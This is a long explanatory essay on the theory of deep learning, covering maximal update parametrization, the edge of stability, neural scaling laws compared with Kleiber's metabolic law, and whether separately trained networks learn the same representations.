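The rich limit led to the field's best-known practical result. Companies can't afford to train a large model many times to find the best learning rate, and a rate that suits a small model usually doesn't suit a wider one. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to adjust the settings so that a network keeps learning features at any width, a method they called the maximal update parametrization, or μP.

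The rule for hidden layers follows from the number of inputs each neuron has. Adam, the usual method for training large models, rescales its steps so that each weight changes by roughly the learning rate η, however steep the slope of the loss is. A hidden neuron adds up signals from all n neurons in the layer below. If their weights all change by η in a coordinated way, the sum changes by about nη. To keep this change the same in a wider network, one has to make η inversely proportional to n.

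Suppose the best learning rate for a model 500 neurons wide is 0.004. In a model 20 times as wide, at 10,000 neurons, the hidden layers should have a rate of 0.0002. The first layer keeps the rate of 0.004 because the number of inputs hasn't changed. The last layer also keeps its rate, but the network divides that layer's output by 20.

This is the theory's clearest success at predicting something in advance. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. In another experiment, under the standard settings, the best learning rate fell as models got wider, but it stayed nearly constant under μP.

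The theory gives only how the best learning rate changes, so someone still has to find the rate for the small model by trial and error, much as an engineer has to measure the stiffness of a spring. Lavie and colleagues list other limits. The small model has to train on the same data as the large one, which usually takes much longer than is efficient for its size. It also can't be too small, though a width of about 500 is often enough. Even then, the transferred settings are sometimes not the best ones. Other researchers have successfully transferred learning rates with the standard settings by choosing a separate rate for each layer.

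Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. The theory describes the limit of infinite width, but transferring settings between two real models works only if the best settings stop changing at widths people actually use. Depth is less settled, because there are two ways to take a network to infinite depth, they lead to different solutions, and theorists don't yet know which matters more.

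Many theorists nevertheless believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer simulation approximates a continuous fluid flow by calculating it at a grid of points. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. It implies that a network's finite size saves money and time but usually makes the network perform worse. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide. Simon has shown that it holds for one class of models, but those models don't learn features.

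### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how sharply the loss can curve. On the simplest curved loss, ½Sx², the slope at x is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature S of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x lands further away. After fifty steps from a starting distance of 1, x is about 0.005 from the bottom in the first case and about 117 in the second. The steps converge when S is below 2/η, which here is 200, and diverge when S is above it.

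The curvature of a network's loss differs by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. According to textbook theory, the sharpness should stay below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, for training to succeed. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training a small network on 5,000 photographs, using all of them at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss shot up.

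But training recovered. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. They saw the same pattern in a range of networks and tasks, and named it the edge of stability. When they used steps small enough that the sharpness never reached the limit, it rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200 in one image classifier.

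No theory had predicted this. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had more or less conjectured it in 2020, but based on experiments. The textbook calculation did correctly predict the sharpness limit for momentum, a method in which each step also includes a fraction of the previous one. For the most common version, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is that fraction, so it is 380 when η is 0.01 and β is 0.9. At each setting Cohen and colleagues tried, the sharpness rose to the calculated limit and stayed there.

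Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training recovers. Suppose the weights are bouncing between the walls of a valley, where x is their distance from the middle, y is their position along the valley, and the curvature S of the walls increases with y. The loss is ½S(y)x², so its slope along the valley is ½S′(y)x², where S′ is the rate at which S increases with y. Gradient descent moves down this slope, towards lower curvature, and it moves faster when the bounces are larger. Once the curvature falls below 2/η, the bounces shrink and the sharpness can rise again. The textbook theory leaves out this effect because it treats S as constant.

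In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) turned the explanation into numerical predictions. They derived an equation for the path the weights follow once the oscillations are averaged out. Their derivation was informal, but the equation closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical kinds of network over long stretches of training. Solving it requires the slope and curvature of the network's loss all along the path, so it can help explain a training run but can't replace it.

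The sharpness levels off cleanly at 2/η only when every step uses all the training data, which people almost never do in practice. With small random batches, the sharpness still depends on the learning rate but doesn't level off at any particular value. No one has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. It rises less in wide networks and doesn't rise in infinitely wide lazy ones, so the theory of lazy training can't explain the edge of stability. When Imbue asked Simon how to use the result to choose a learning rate, Simon said it was hard to answer because many other things affect the choice.

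Two papers from 2026 add to the theory. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* derives the 2/η limit in a new way, from a function of two successive positions of the weights. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* finds that the sharpness rises only under certain conditions, one of which is that it starts below the level where it would settle. It also finds that the limit needs a correction that depends on the training method.

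### Whether the theory is useful

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC isn't convinced that deep learning will have some theory, and is less convinced that the theory will be broad or useful. One complaint is that theorists have mostly explained things people already knew. That is true of the plateaus in learning and the edge of stability, but less true of the calculated errors of lazy networks, the limits for momentum and, above all, learning-rate transfer.

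LawrenceC names learning-rate transfer as the exception, but adds that engineers could have found the rules by experiment or from much simpler models. The engineers LawrenceC had talked to did not find such theories useful for large language models. Simon told Imbue that companies used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it is now part of how people think about making models larger. LawrenceC and Simon could both be right, because an engineer can use a formula without caring whether it came from theory or from measurements. Simon also says that large companies have whole teams measuring how the best settings change with size. The method's practical benefit seems real, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the theory.

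A reader defended the theory in the comments by comparing it to the study of single neurons. Neuroscientists can't explain a brain by studying single neurons, but they can find out how much of its complexity lies inside the cells and how much in their arrangement. LawrenceC replied that simple models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. At least one leading AI company uses techniques that came from these models.

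LawrenceC's most serious objection is that learning mechanics, even if it succeeds, would be too narrow to count as a scientific theory of deep learning. It wouldn't reveal the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and nobody could use it to check a model for hidden goals.

Simon and colleagues anticipated much of this in their paper. They answer people who point out that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that deep learning has worked well only recently, that theorists now have far more to observe and can test ideas quickly, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They agree that explaining large language models will take a long time. Meanwhile, they expect to find "local theories" that help with one task, such as setting learning rates, designing better training methods or tracing a model's answers to its training data. They also discuss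 whether people need a theory of data instead, and whether AI will understand itself before people do.

They largely concede the point about scope, writing that a mathematical theory of training will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They leave those questions to interpretability and the study of behaviour, but hope to give interpretability researchers a firmer basis for their assumptions, such as the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal values. *How are linear representations learned* (2026) takes a step towards this by giving exact solutions for how such representations develop in linear networks and extending part of the analysis to nonlinear ones.

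The disagreement is therefore partly about the title. Population genetics doesn't explain how a liver works, and few biologists consider that a flaw. But many people who want a theory of deep learning want to know what a particular model will do, which learning mechanics isn't designed to predict.

### Learning mechanics and the four marks

The table compares the three main results on the four marks of a physical theory.

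| | Deep linear networks | Infinite width | Edge of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | Narrow, though nonlinear networks often learn in a similar order | Most kinds of network, if they are wide enough | Many networks and tasks, but only when each step uses all the data |
| Derivation from few principles | Complete, given the assumptions | Complete for infinite networks | Covers the limit and the recovery, but not the rise in sharpness |
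| Exact prediction in advance | When the network learns each component | Errors of lazy networks; how the best learning rate changes with width | Limits for momentum; smoothed loss curves |
| Known limits of validity | Clear assumptions, but no estimate of the error when they fail | A rule of thumb for how wide is wide enough | A list of exceptions, but no general formula for them |

Each result has some of the marks, but none has all four as clearly as the pendulum formula does. The theory of deep linear networks has the most complete derivation and the narrowest scope. The edge of stability appears in a wide range of networks, but theorists can derive only part of it. Learning-rate transfer does best overall because it follows from a general argument and gives a usable numerical prediction, though it covers only one question about training.

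The results also don't yet form a single theory. The output of a deep linear network is linear in the data but nonlinear in the parameters, while the output of a lazy network is linear in the parameters but nonlinear in the data. Real networks are nonlinear in both. Theorists have solved a few special cases that are nonlinear in both, but Simon and colleagues put a general model at the top of their list of open problems. Simon told Imbue that their team had found a promising class of functions, whose training they could solve in many cases.

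All these results start from gradient descent, which plays a role like that of Newton's second law. The loss, which depends on the data, has to be specified separately, as the forces do in Newton's law. Theorists can write down the loss for a particular data set, but for images or text they have no equivalent of the law of gravitation that would let them calculate what a network will learn. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to solve this problem, among others, in the next decade.

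## Whether scaling laws in organisms and networks are laws

Engineers can often forecast a network's loss before they train it, by training smaller networks, fitting a formula to the results and extrapolating, though nobody can yet calculate what the network will learn from a body of text. The formula is usually a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor. Biologists have had such a formula for nearly a century and still argue about whether it is a law.

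### Kleiber's law

In 1932 Max Kleiber compared the resting metabolic rates of 13 species, from doves to steers. As *A common origin for 3/4- and 2/3-power rules in metabolic scaling* (2015) recounts, Kleiber found that

B ∝ M^(3/4),

where B is the rate at which an animal uses energy at rest and M is its mass. Most biologists had previously accepted the surface law, which assumes that animals can produce heat only as fast as they lose it through the skin. Surface area grows as M^(2/3), so the surface law gives an exponent of 2/3.

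A 500-kilogram horse weighs 10,000 times as much as a 50-gram gerbil. If energy use scales as mass to the power 3/4, the horse uses 1,000 times as much energy. If the exponent is 2/3, it uses about 464 times as much. The two predictions differ by more than a factor of two over this range, but by only 21 percent between animals whose masses differ tenfold. Ordinary variation among species can easily hide a difference that small.

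### A derivation from blood vessels

The physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation in 1997. They thought that the network of vessels that supplies the body limits its metabolism. They assumed that capillaries are the same size in all mammals, that metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, K, and that blood volume is proportional to body mass. Suppose that every vessel splits into n smaller ones. The argument then runs as follows:

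1. The vessels at each level have to supply the whole body. Each one supplies a region whose volume is proportional to the cube of the vessel's length. The next level has n times as many vessels, so each supplies 1/n of the volume and is n^(−1/3) times as long.
2. The heart pumps blood in pulses, which waste energy if they bounce back at a fork. To prevent this, the branches need the same total cross-section as the vessel they came from.
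3. Every level therefore has the same total cross-section, which is proportional to K. A level's blood volume is its cross-section times its length, so the longest vessels hold most of the blood.
4. Vessels get longer by a factor of n^(1/3) at each level up from the capillaries, so the main vessel is K^(1/3) times as long as a capillary. Blood volume is then proportional to K × K^(1/3) = K^(4/3).
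5. Since blood volume is proportional to M, K is proportional to M^(3/4), and so is metabolic rate.

The horse, for example, has 1,000 times as many capillaries as the gerbil. Its vessels have 1,000 times the total cross-section and its main vessel is ten times as long, so it needs 10,000 times as much blood, which is how much an animal of its mass has. The 3 in the exponent 3/4 comes from the three dimensions of space. In d dimensions, the same argument gives an exponent of d/(d + 1).

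The second step is the most doubtful. In small vessels, friction smooths out the pulses and the blood flows steadily. The arrangement that uses the least energy then follows Murray's law, in which the cube of a vessel's radius equals the sum of the cubes of its branches' radii. Every level then holds the same volume of blood, so blood volume is nearly proportional to K and the exponent is close to 1. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz raised this problem in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) gives a formula that covers both cases. If the radii obey a rule like Murray's with the power a instead of 3, the metabolic exponent is 3a/(6 + a), which is 3/4 when a is 2 and 1 when a is 3.

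### A line that curves

Real animals have both kinds of vessel. Steady flow prevails in a larger share of a small mammal's network, so the full theory predicts an exponent closer to 1 among small mammals, falling towards 3/4 among large ones. In measurements, the exponent instead rises with body size. *A common origin for 3/4- and 2/3-power rules in metabolic scaling* cites evidence for an exponent of 2/3 in animals of about 10 kilograms or less. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the data for mammals curve upwards on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) notes that the full theory predicts the opposite curvature. This mismatch counts heavily against the theory, because the curvature was a new prediction, whereas West, Brown and Enquist knew the figure of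 3/4 before they derived it.

The exponent also differs between groups of organisms. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) quotes an analysis of 127 published exponents, which concluded that there is "no single true allometric exponent" relating metabolic rate to mass. Although measurements now cover more than twenty powers of ten in mass, Ilker and colleagues report that biologists still disagree about both the statistics and the cause. Rival theories explain the scaling by heat loss, by the strength that a large body needs, or by how organisms divide energy between growth and upkeep. Biologists agree that large mammals use less energy per gram than small ones, but they dispute whether one exponent describes them all.

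### Two formulas for language models

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of a language model falls as a power law in each of three quantities: its number of parameters N, the number of tokens D in its training text (a token is a word or part of one), and the computing power C that goes into training it. For size and data together they proposed

L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β,

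where N₀, D₀, α and β are constants to fit. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla formula after a model from the same work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word. The other two terms make up the reducible loss.

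For a hundredfold increase in computation, Kaplan's results implied training a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's implied increasing both tenfold. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text, using about the same amount of computation.

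Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. According to figures in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this omits 93.5 percent of the parameters in a model with 5 million but only 8.4 percent in one with 900 million. Because the omission shrinks the count proportionally most for small models, the best size seems to grow faster with computing power than it does. Other causes included how Kaplan's team tuned the training of small models.

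In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov reproduced both teams' results with networks of only two layers. The best network size and the best amount of data grew with compute (C) at almost the same rate when they counted every parameter. When they left out the embeddings, the best size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73.

### What an exponent of 0.05 means

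Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power. Their formula has no irreducible loss, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, finds that values near 0.05 come from fits that leave it out. The exponent may therefore not apply to the reducible loss. If it did, halving the reducible loss would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power.

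The Chinchilla formula gives a higher exponent. Computing power C is about 6ND, so if the best model size N grows as C^a, the best amount of data D grows as C^(1−a). At the best split, the size and data terms shrink at the same rate, since otherwise shifting computing power towards the slower one would lower the loss, so aα = (1 − a)β. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data and got α = 0.347 and β = 0.367, which makes a about 0.51 and the exponent for computing power aα = 0.178. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 49 times the computing power, rather than a million times.

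The two formulas can still agree closely over the range that people have measured, and for the next model, but give very different forecasts far beyond that range. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.8 and a model's total loss is 2.8. With 49 times the computing power, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.3, and so does a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05. With a million times the computing power, the Chinchilla formula predicts about 1.9, while the pure power law predicts 1.4, which is impossible because even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.8.

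Later researchers have found faults in the Chinchilla formula too. Hoffmann's published value for β was 0.28, and a 2024 replication raised it to 0.37 after correcting errors in the fitting. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately and got data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is inaccurate when a model has very little or very much text for its size, because it treats the effects of size and data as independent. Adding one exponent that links them cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, let the curve bend in several places and got considerably better extrapolations, though with many more constants to fit. The practical advice has held up better than the formula, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal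 Scaling* (2025) confirmed it under a range of changes to the analysis.

### Whether the power laws come from the data

The most popular explanation is that networks' power laws come from power laws in their data. Suppose a model has to learn many separate facts, and the importance of the kth most common fact is proportional to 1/k^1.5. If a model with N parameters learns the N most common facts, the total importance of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so a model four times as large would have half the reducible loss. Language does contain power laws, including Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

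Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, work this idea out exactly for a simplified network. In their model, a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss, and the loss stops falling where the data's power law ends. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, also derive an exponent that depends on how redundant the data are, so on their account the exponent can't be the same for all data.

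Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They made a graph of about 8,000 points and joined pairs of them at random with about 50,000 lines. A walker moved from point to point, choosing each line with equal probability, and a two-layer transformer learned to predict the next point. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss followed one closely. Power laws fitted the results with about 7 times less squared error than exponential curves when the network's size varied, and 24 times less when the amount of data varied.

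They then trained similar networks on data that were progressively more like language. The table gives the average exponents.

| Training data | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
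| Web pages | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require one in the data, but the exponent for size does depend on the data. The result for random walks is also less surprising than it sounds, because a program that only counted how often each point followed another would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. It is harder to explain the much smaller exponents found for language.

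### The claim that the exponents are universal

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models all have the same exponents and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ,

where m is the network's width and ℓ its number of layers. They trace the exponent of 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because the gradient fades in a particular way as the predictions become more confident. The width term comes from superposition, because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. The depth term arises because most layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly cancel.

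A network of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the two loss terms for width and depth fall as N^(−1/3). With the best split of computing power C between network size and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much computing power.

Liu and Gore checked the time exponent on Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the exponent vary for four of the models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted all three exponents to about 200 of Hoffmann's training runs in a companion paper, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). They got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width exponent agrees well with the theory. The depth exponent is too uncertain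 to be much of a test, and the data exponent is below 1/3 by more than three times its stated error.

Liu and Gore borrow the word "universality" from the physics of critical points, but nobody has an equivalent of the renormalization group for real language models. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) carried out a renormalization group calculation for simplified networks. They point out that researchers still don't know precisely what "scale" means in data or in a model, and so don't know precisely which details to average away.

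### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did what Simon and colleagues say no framework can yet do reliably across realistic settings, for two collections of text. They predicted the exponent for data from two measurements:

1. The next token becomes easier to predict as a model takes more of the preceding text into account. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).
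2. Tokens are less closely correlated the further apart they are. At a distance of n, the correlation is proportional to n^(−β).

With P tokens of training text, chance produces false correlations of about 1/√P. A real correlation stands out only if it is stronger than this, so a model can learn to use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns everything within that range, what remains is the uncertainty that more distant tokens would have removed, and the reducible loss falls as

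P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they predicted 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset, and the losses followed the predicted slopes within the uncertainties over most of the range they could test.

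This is closer to a derivation in physics than a fit is, because nobody adjusted the two constants to match the slope. But the constants are not wholly independent of neural networks. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their largest trained models, because estimating it directly would take far too much text. Different architectures and a method that isn't a neural network all gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The test was also limited to distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use more than 100,000.

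Their exponents are about half of Liu and Gore's 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, when a model's predictions are still vague, the exponent would depend on the data. Later, when the predictions are confident, it would settle at 1/3.

### Which changes the laws survive

If a relation is more of a law the more changes it holds under, the scaling laws of networks have an advantage over Kleiber's law, because researchers can test them by changing one thing about a network and retraining it. Biologists can't make an animal ten times heavier and measure its metabolic rate again, so they have to compare species that differ in many other ways.

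Evidence is mixed on whether the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, affects the scaling exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compared five optimizers on a simplified model with fixed random features. On data with a spectrum like that of language, the exponent for size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a method that adjusts each step to the model's geometry. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this carries over to large language models, where the evidence so far points to a much smaller effect. One study in the survey of exponents found values between 0.049 and 0.051 for every optimizer, with the better ones lowering the whole curve without changing its slope.

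Architecture matters more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. This widening gap means that the exponents differ.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, changed the exponent within the transformer family by adding layers partway through training. Their networks matched the loss of a standard transformer with 1.55 times less computing power at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹. The larger run used eight times the computing power of any run in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. A smaller change, which rescales the signal between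 blocks of layers and adds back an earlier signal, also raised the exponent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture affects only the coefficients, though Liu and Gore allow for other families of networks with different exponents.

Altering the data can leave the exponent unchanged if no information is lost. In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) re-encoded text, images and speech reversibly, and the scaling curves hardly moved. When they discarded information, for example by merging similar tokens, the loss levelled off early, as their theory predicts. They also offer a proof that reversible changes preserve the exponents, but it applies to an ideal learner. Encryption is reversible, but no one expects a real network to learn as much from well-encrypted text as from the original. Lavie and colleagues add that the exponent can depend on how researchers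 prepare the data and whether the network learns features.

| Change | Power-law form | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals to large ones | Bends | Rises |
| One group of organisms to another | Roughly holds | Varies |
| Random walks to language | Holds | Falls |
| Reversible re-encoding of data | Holds | Same in the cases tested |
| Discarding information | Levels off at a higher loss | Same, if the theory is right |
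| Optimizer | Holds | Nearly the same in language models, different in a simplified model |
| LSTM to transformer | Holds | Rises |
| Adding layers during training | Holds | Rises slightly |

In both organisms and networks, the form of a scaling law holds across more changes than its exponent does. Researchers often have to measure the exponent again for a new case, which makes both laws more like Hooke's law than like the law of a critical point. A good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because a curve with several adjustable constants can fit many smooth declines. Still, a formula that correctly predicts the result of a run eight times larger than any it was fitted to does more than summarize past results.

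### What a derivation would have to predict

West, Brown and Enquist's theory shows that deriving the accepted exponent isn't enough. A better theory of metabolism would have to predict the upward curve for mammals and the different exponents of other groups from features of their bodies that biologists can measure separately.

A theory of neural scaling would have to predict the exponent from the data, architecture and training method before anyone trains the network. It would also have to explain why adding layers during training changes the exponent but changing the optimizer barely does, and predict where the power law bends or stops. The irreducible loss matters too, because a small error in it can greatly change the fitted exponent.

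The existing theories' predictions already differ enough to test. For text like TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent implies that ten times as much data removes 35 percent of the reducible loss, while Liu and Gore's implies 54 percent. If both are right at different stages, a complete theory should predict how much training it takes for the figure to change from 35 to 54 percent.

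## Whether separately trained networks learn the same things

A scaling law predicts a network's loss, but two networks with the same loss may have learned different things. Each training run starts from random parameters and usually takes its examples in a random order. If what a network learns depends on this randomness, Beatty's objection to biological laws also applies to general claims about networks. A circuit traced in one network may not exist in the next. If the randomness makes no difference, there is more likely to be a simple explanation of what networks learn. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour shared by many networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common. They compare this to universality in physics and to convergent evolution, in which species with similar problems evolve similar solutions.

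People who say that networks converge can mean that the networks perform equally well, represent their inputs in the same way, or use the same algorithm to find their answers. These claims are often confused, but they need different evidence. Equal performance is the easiest to show. After much debate, for example, researchers found that convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when they have similar data, computing power and training methods. But two networks with the same accuracy can still misclassify different images.

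### Image generators that produce the same picture

Researchers can compare the outputs of image generators directly. Most image generators are diffusion models. Engineers add random noise to photographs and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers split 40,000 small pictures of bedrooms into two sets with no pictures in common and trained a network on each. When given the same starting noise, the two networks produced nearly identical bedrooms. These were much more like each other than like the closest picture in either training set, so the networks weren't copying. Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, came to differ even under the same conditions.

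*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) repeats the experiment with faces and a more conventional network. Architecture also seems to matter little. Simon and colleagues reproduce pictures that a transformer and two models based on a convolutional design generated from the same noise, and the pictures look the same. Theorists can partly explain this. They can predict much of what the networks do by assuming that the networks rely mostly on nearby pixels and adapt to the shapes in a picture.

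Separately trained networks do not always learn the same things. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compares two networks trained on different sets of 100,000 faces. Their outputs were similar when they started from heavy noise but differed when they had only a little noise to remove, which suggests that they learned the same overall structure of faces but not the same finest details. Networks trained on 10,000 faces or fewer differed much more at every noise level.

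Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Many diffusion models add fresh noise at each step of generating a picture. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) finds that if two models receive the same fresh noise, their pictures are alike even when each model has trained on only 500 images. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) had found that independently trained models make nearly indistinguishable pictures, but all of the noise was matched, so the shared noise may partly explain the similarity. The bedroom experiment avoids this problem because its networks shared only the starting noise and added none afterwards.

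### Language models trained from different seeds

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from the Pythia family in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they took five models that differed only in their seed, and compared the probabilities that these models gave for the next token at 4,662 places in a text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

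KL = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w)/q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the two models' probabilities for token w. It is zero if the models agree completely. If one model gives two words a 50 percent chance each and the other gives them 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.51.

For about the first 16 steps, the models all treated every token as roughly equally likely. They converged until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the context, and after that they slowly converged again. The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, the models ended up further apart than at the start. The loss fell throughout, so the models were improving even as they diverged.

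*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that two of the 410-million-parameter models, with seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in their loss during training and ended up much further from the others. Fehlauer and colleagues used seed 3, so they probably overestimated how much ordinary runs of that size differ, although a jump in the loss is itself an accident of training.

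Language models that predict text very well must make similar predictions, whatever happens inside them. A model's reducible loss is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, so two models with little reducible loss are both close to the true probabilities and therefore to each other. If each had a reducible loss of 0.02, a standard inequality implies that they would on average place at most 20 percent of the probability differently. Agreement between the outputs of large models is therefore weak evidence that they work in the same way. These Pythia models are also far smaller than current commercial ones, which companies rarely train more than once.

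### Measuring whether representations match

A representation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. Researchers compare two networks by looking at how the representations of different inputs relate to one another within each network. They can't compare the lists entry by entry, because the fifth neuron in one network may not do the same job as the fifth in the other.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) mainly compares networks by their nearest neighbours. For each picture, it lists the pictures that one network represents most similarly, makes the same list for the other network, and counts how many pictures are on both. If each list has ten pictures and three appear on both, the score for that picture is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

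They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision model also represented as similar. Huh and colleagues proposed that all these networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They admit that differences between the senses may limit the convergence, since touch can convey shape but not colour.

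Another test is to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, fitting a simple linear layer between them. If the combination works well, the later layers can use what the early ones produce. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognize objects with one trained to recognize places. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

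Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the way people measured it. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, starts with a table for each network that lists how similar every input is to every other. If K and L are the two tables, after centring, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

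The score is 1 if the tables are proportional, but it is above 0 even if the networks have nothing in common. Suppose both networks produce d random numbers for each of n inputs. Each input's similarity to itself is about d, while its similarity to any other input is about √d in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The n self-similarities then contribute about nd² to the top of the fraction and the other terms roughly cancel out, while the bottom is about nd² + n²d. The score is therefore about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for networks 200 neurons wide and 0.89 for networks 8,192 neurons wide, so wider networks score higher even if they have learned nothing. The nearest-neighbour score with lists of ten is about 10/1,023, or 1 percent, by chance at any width.

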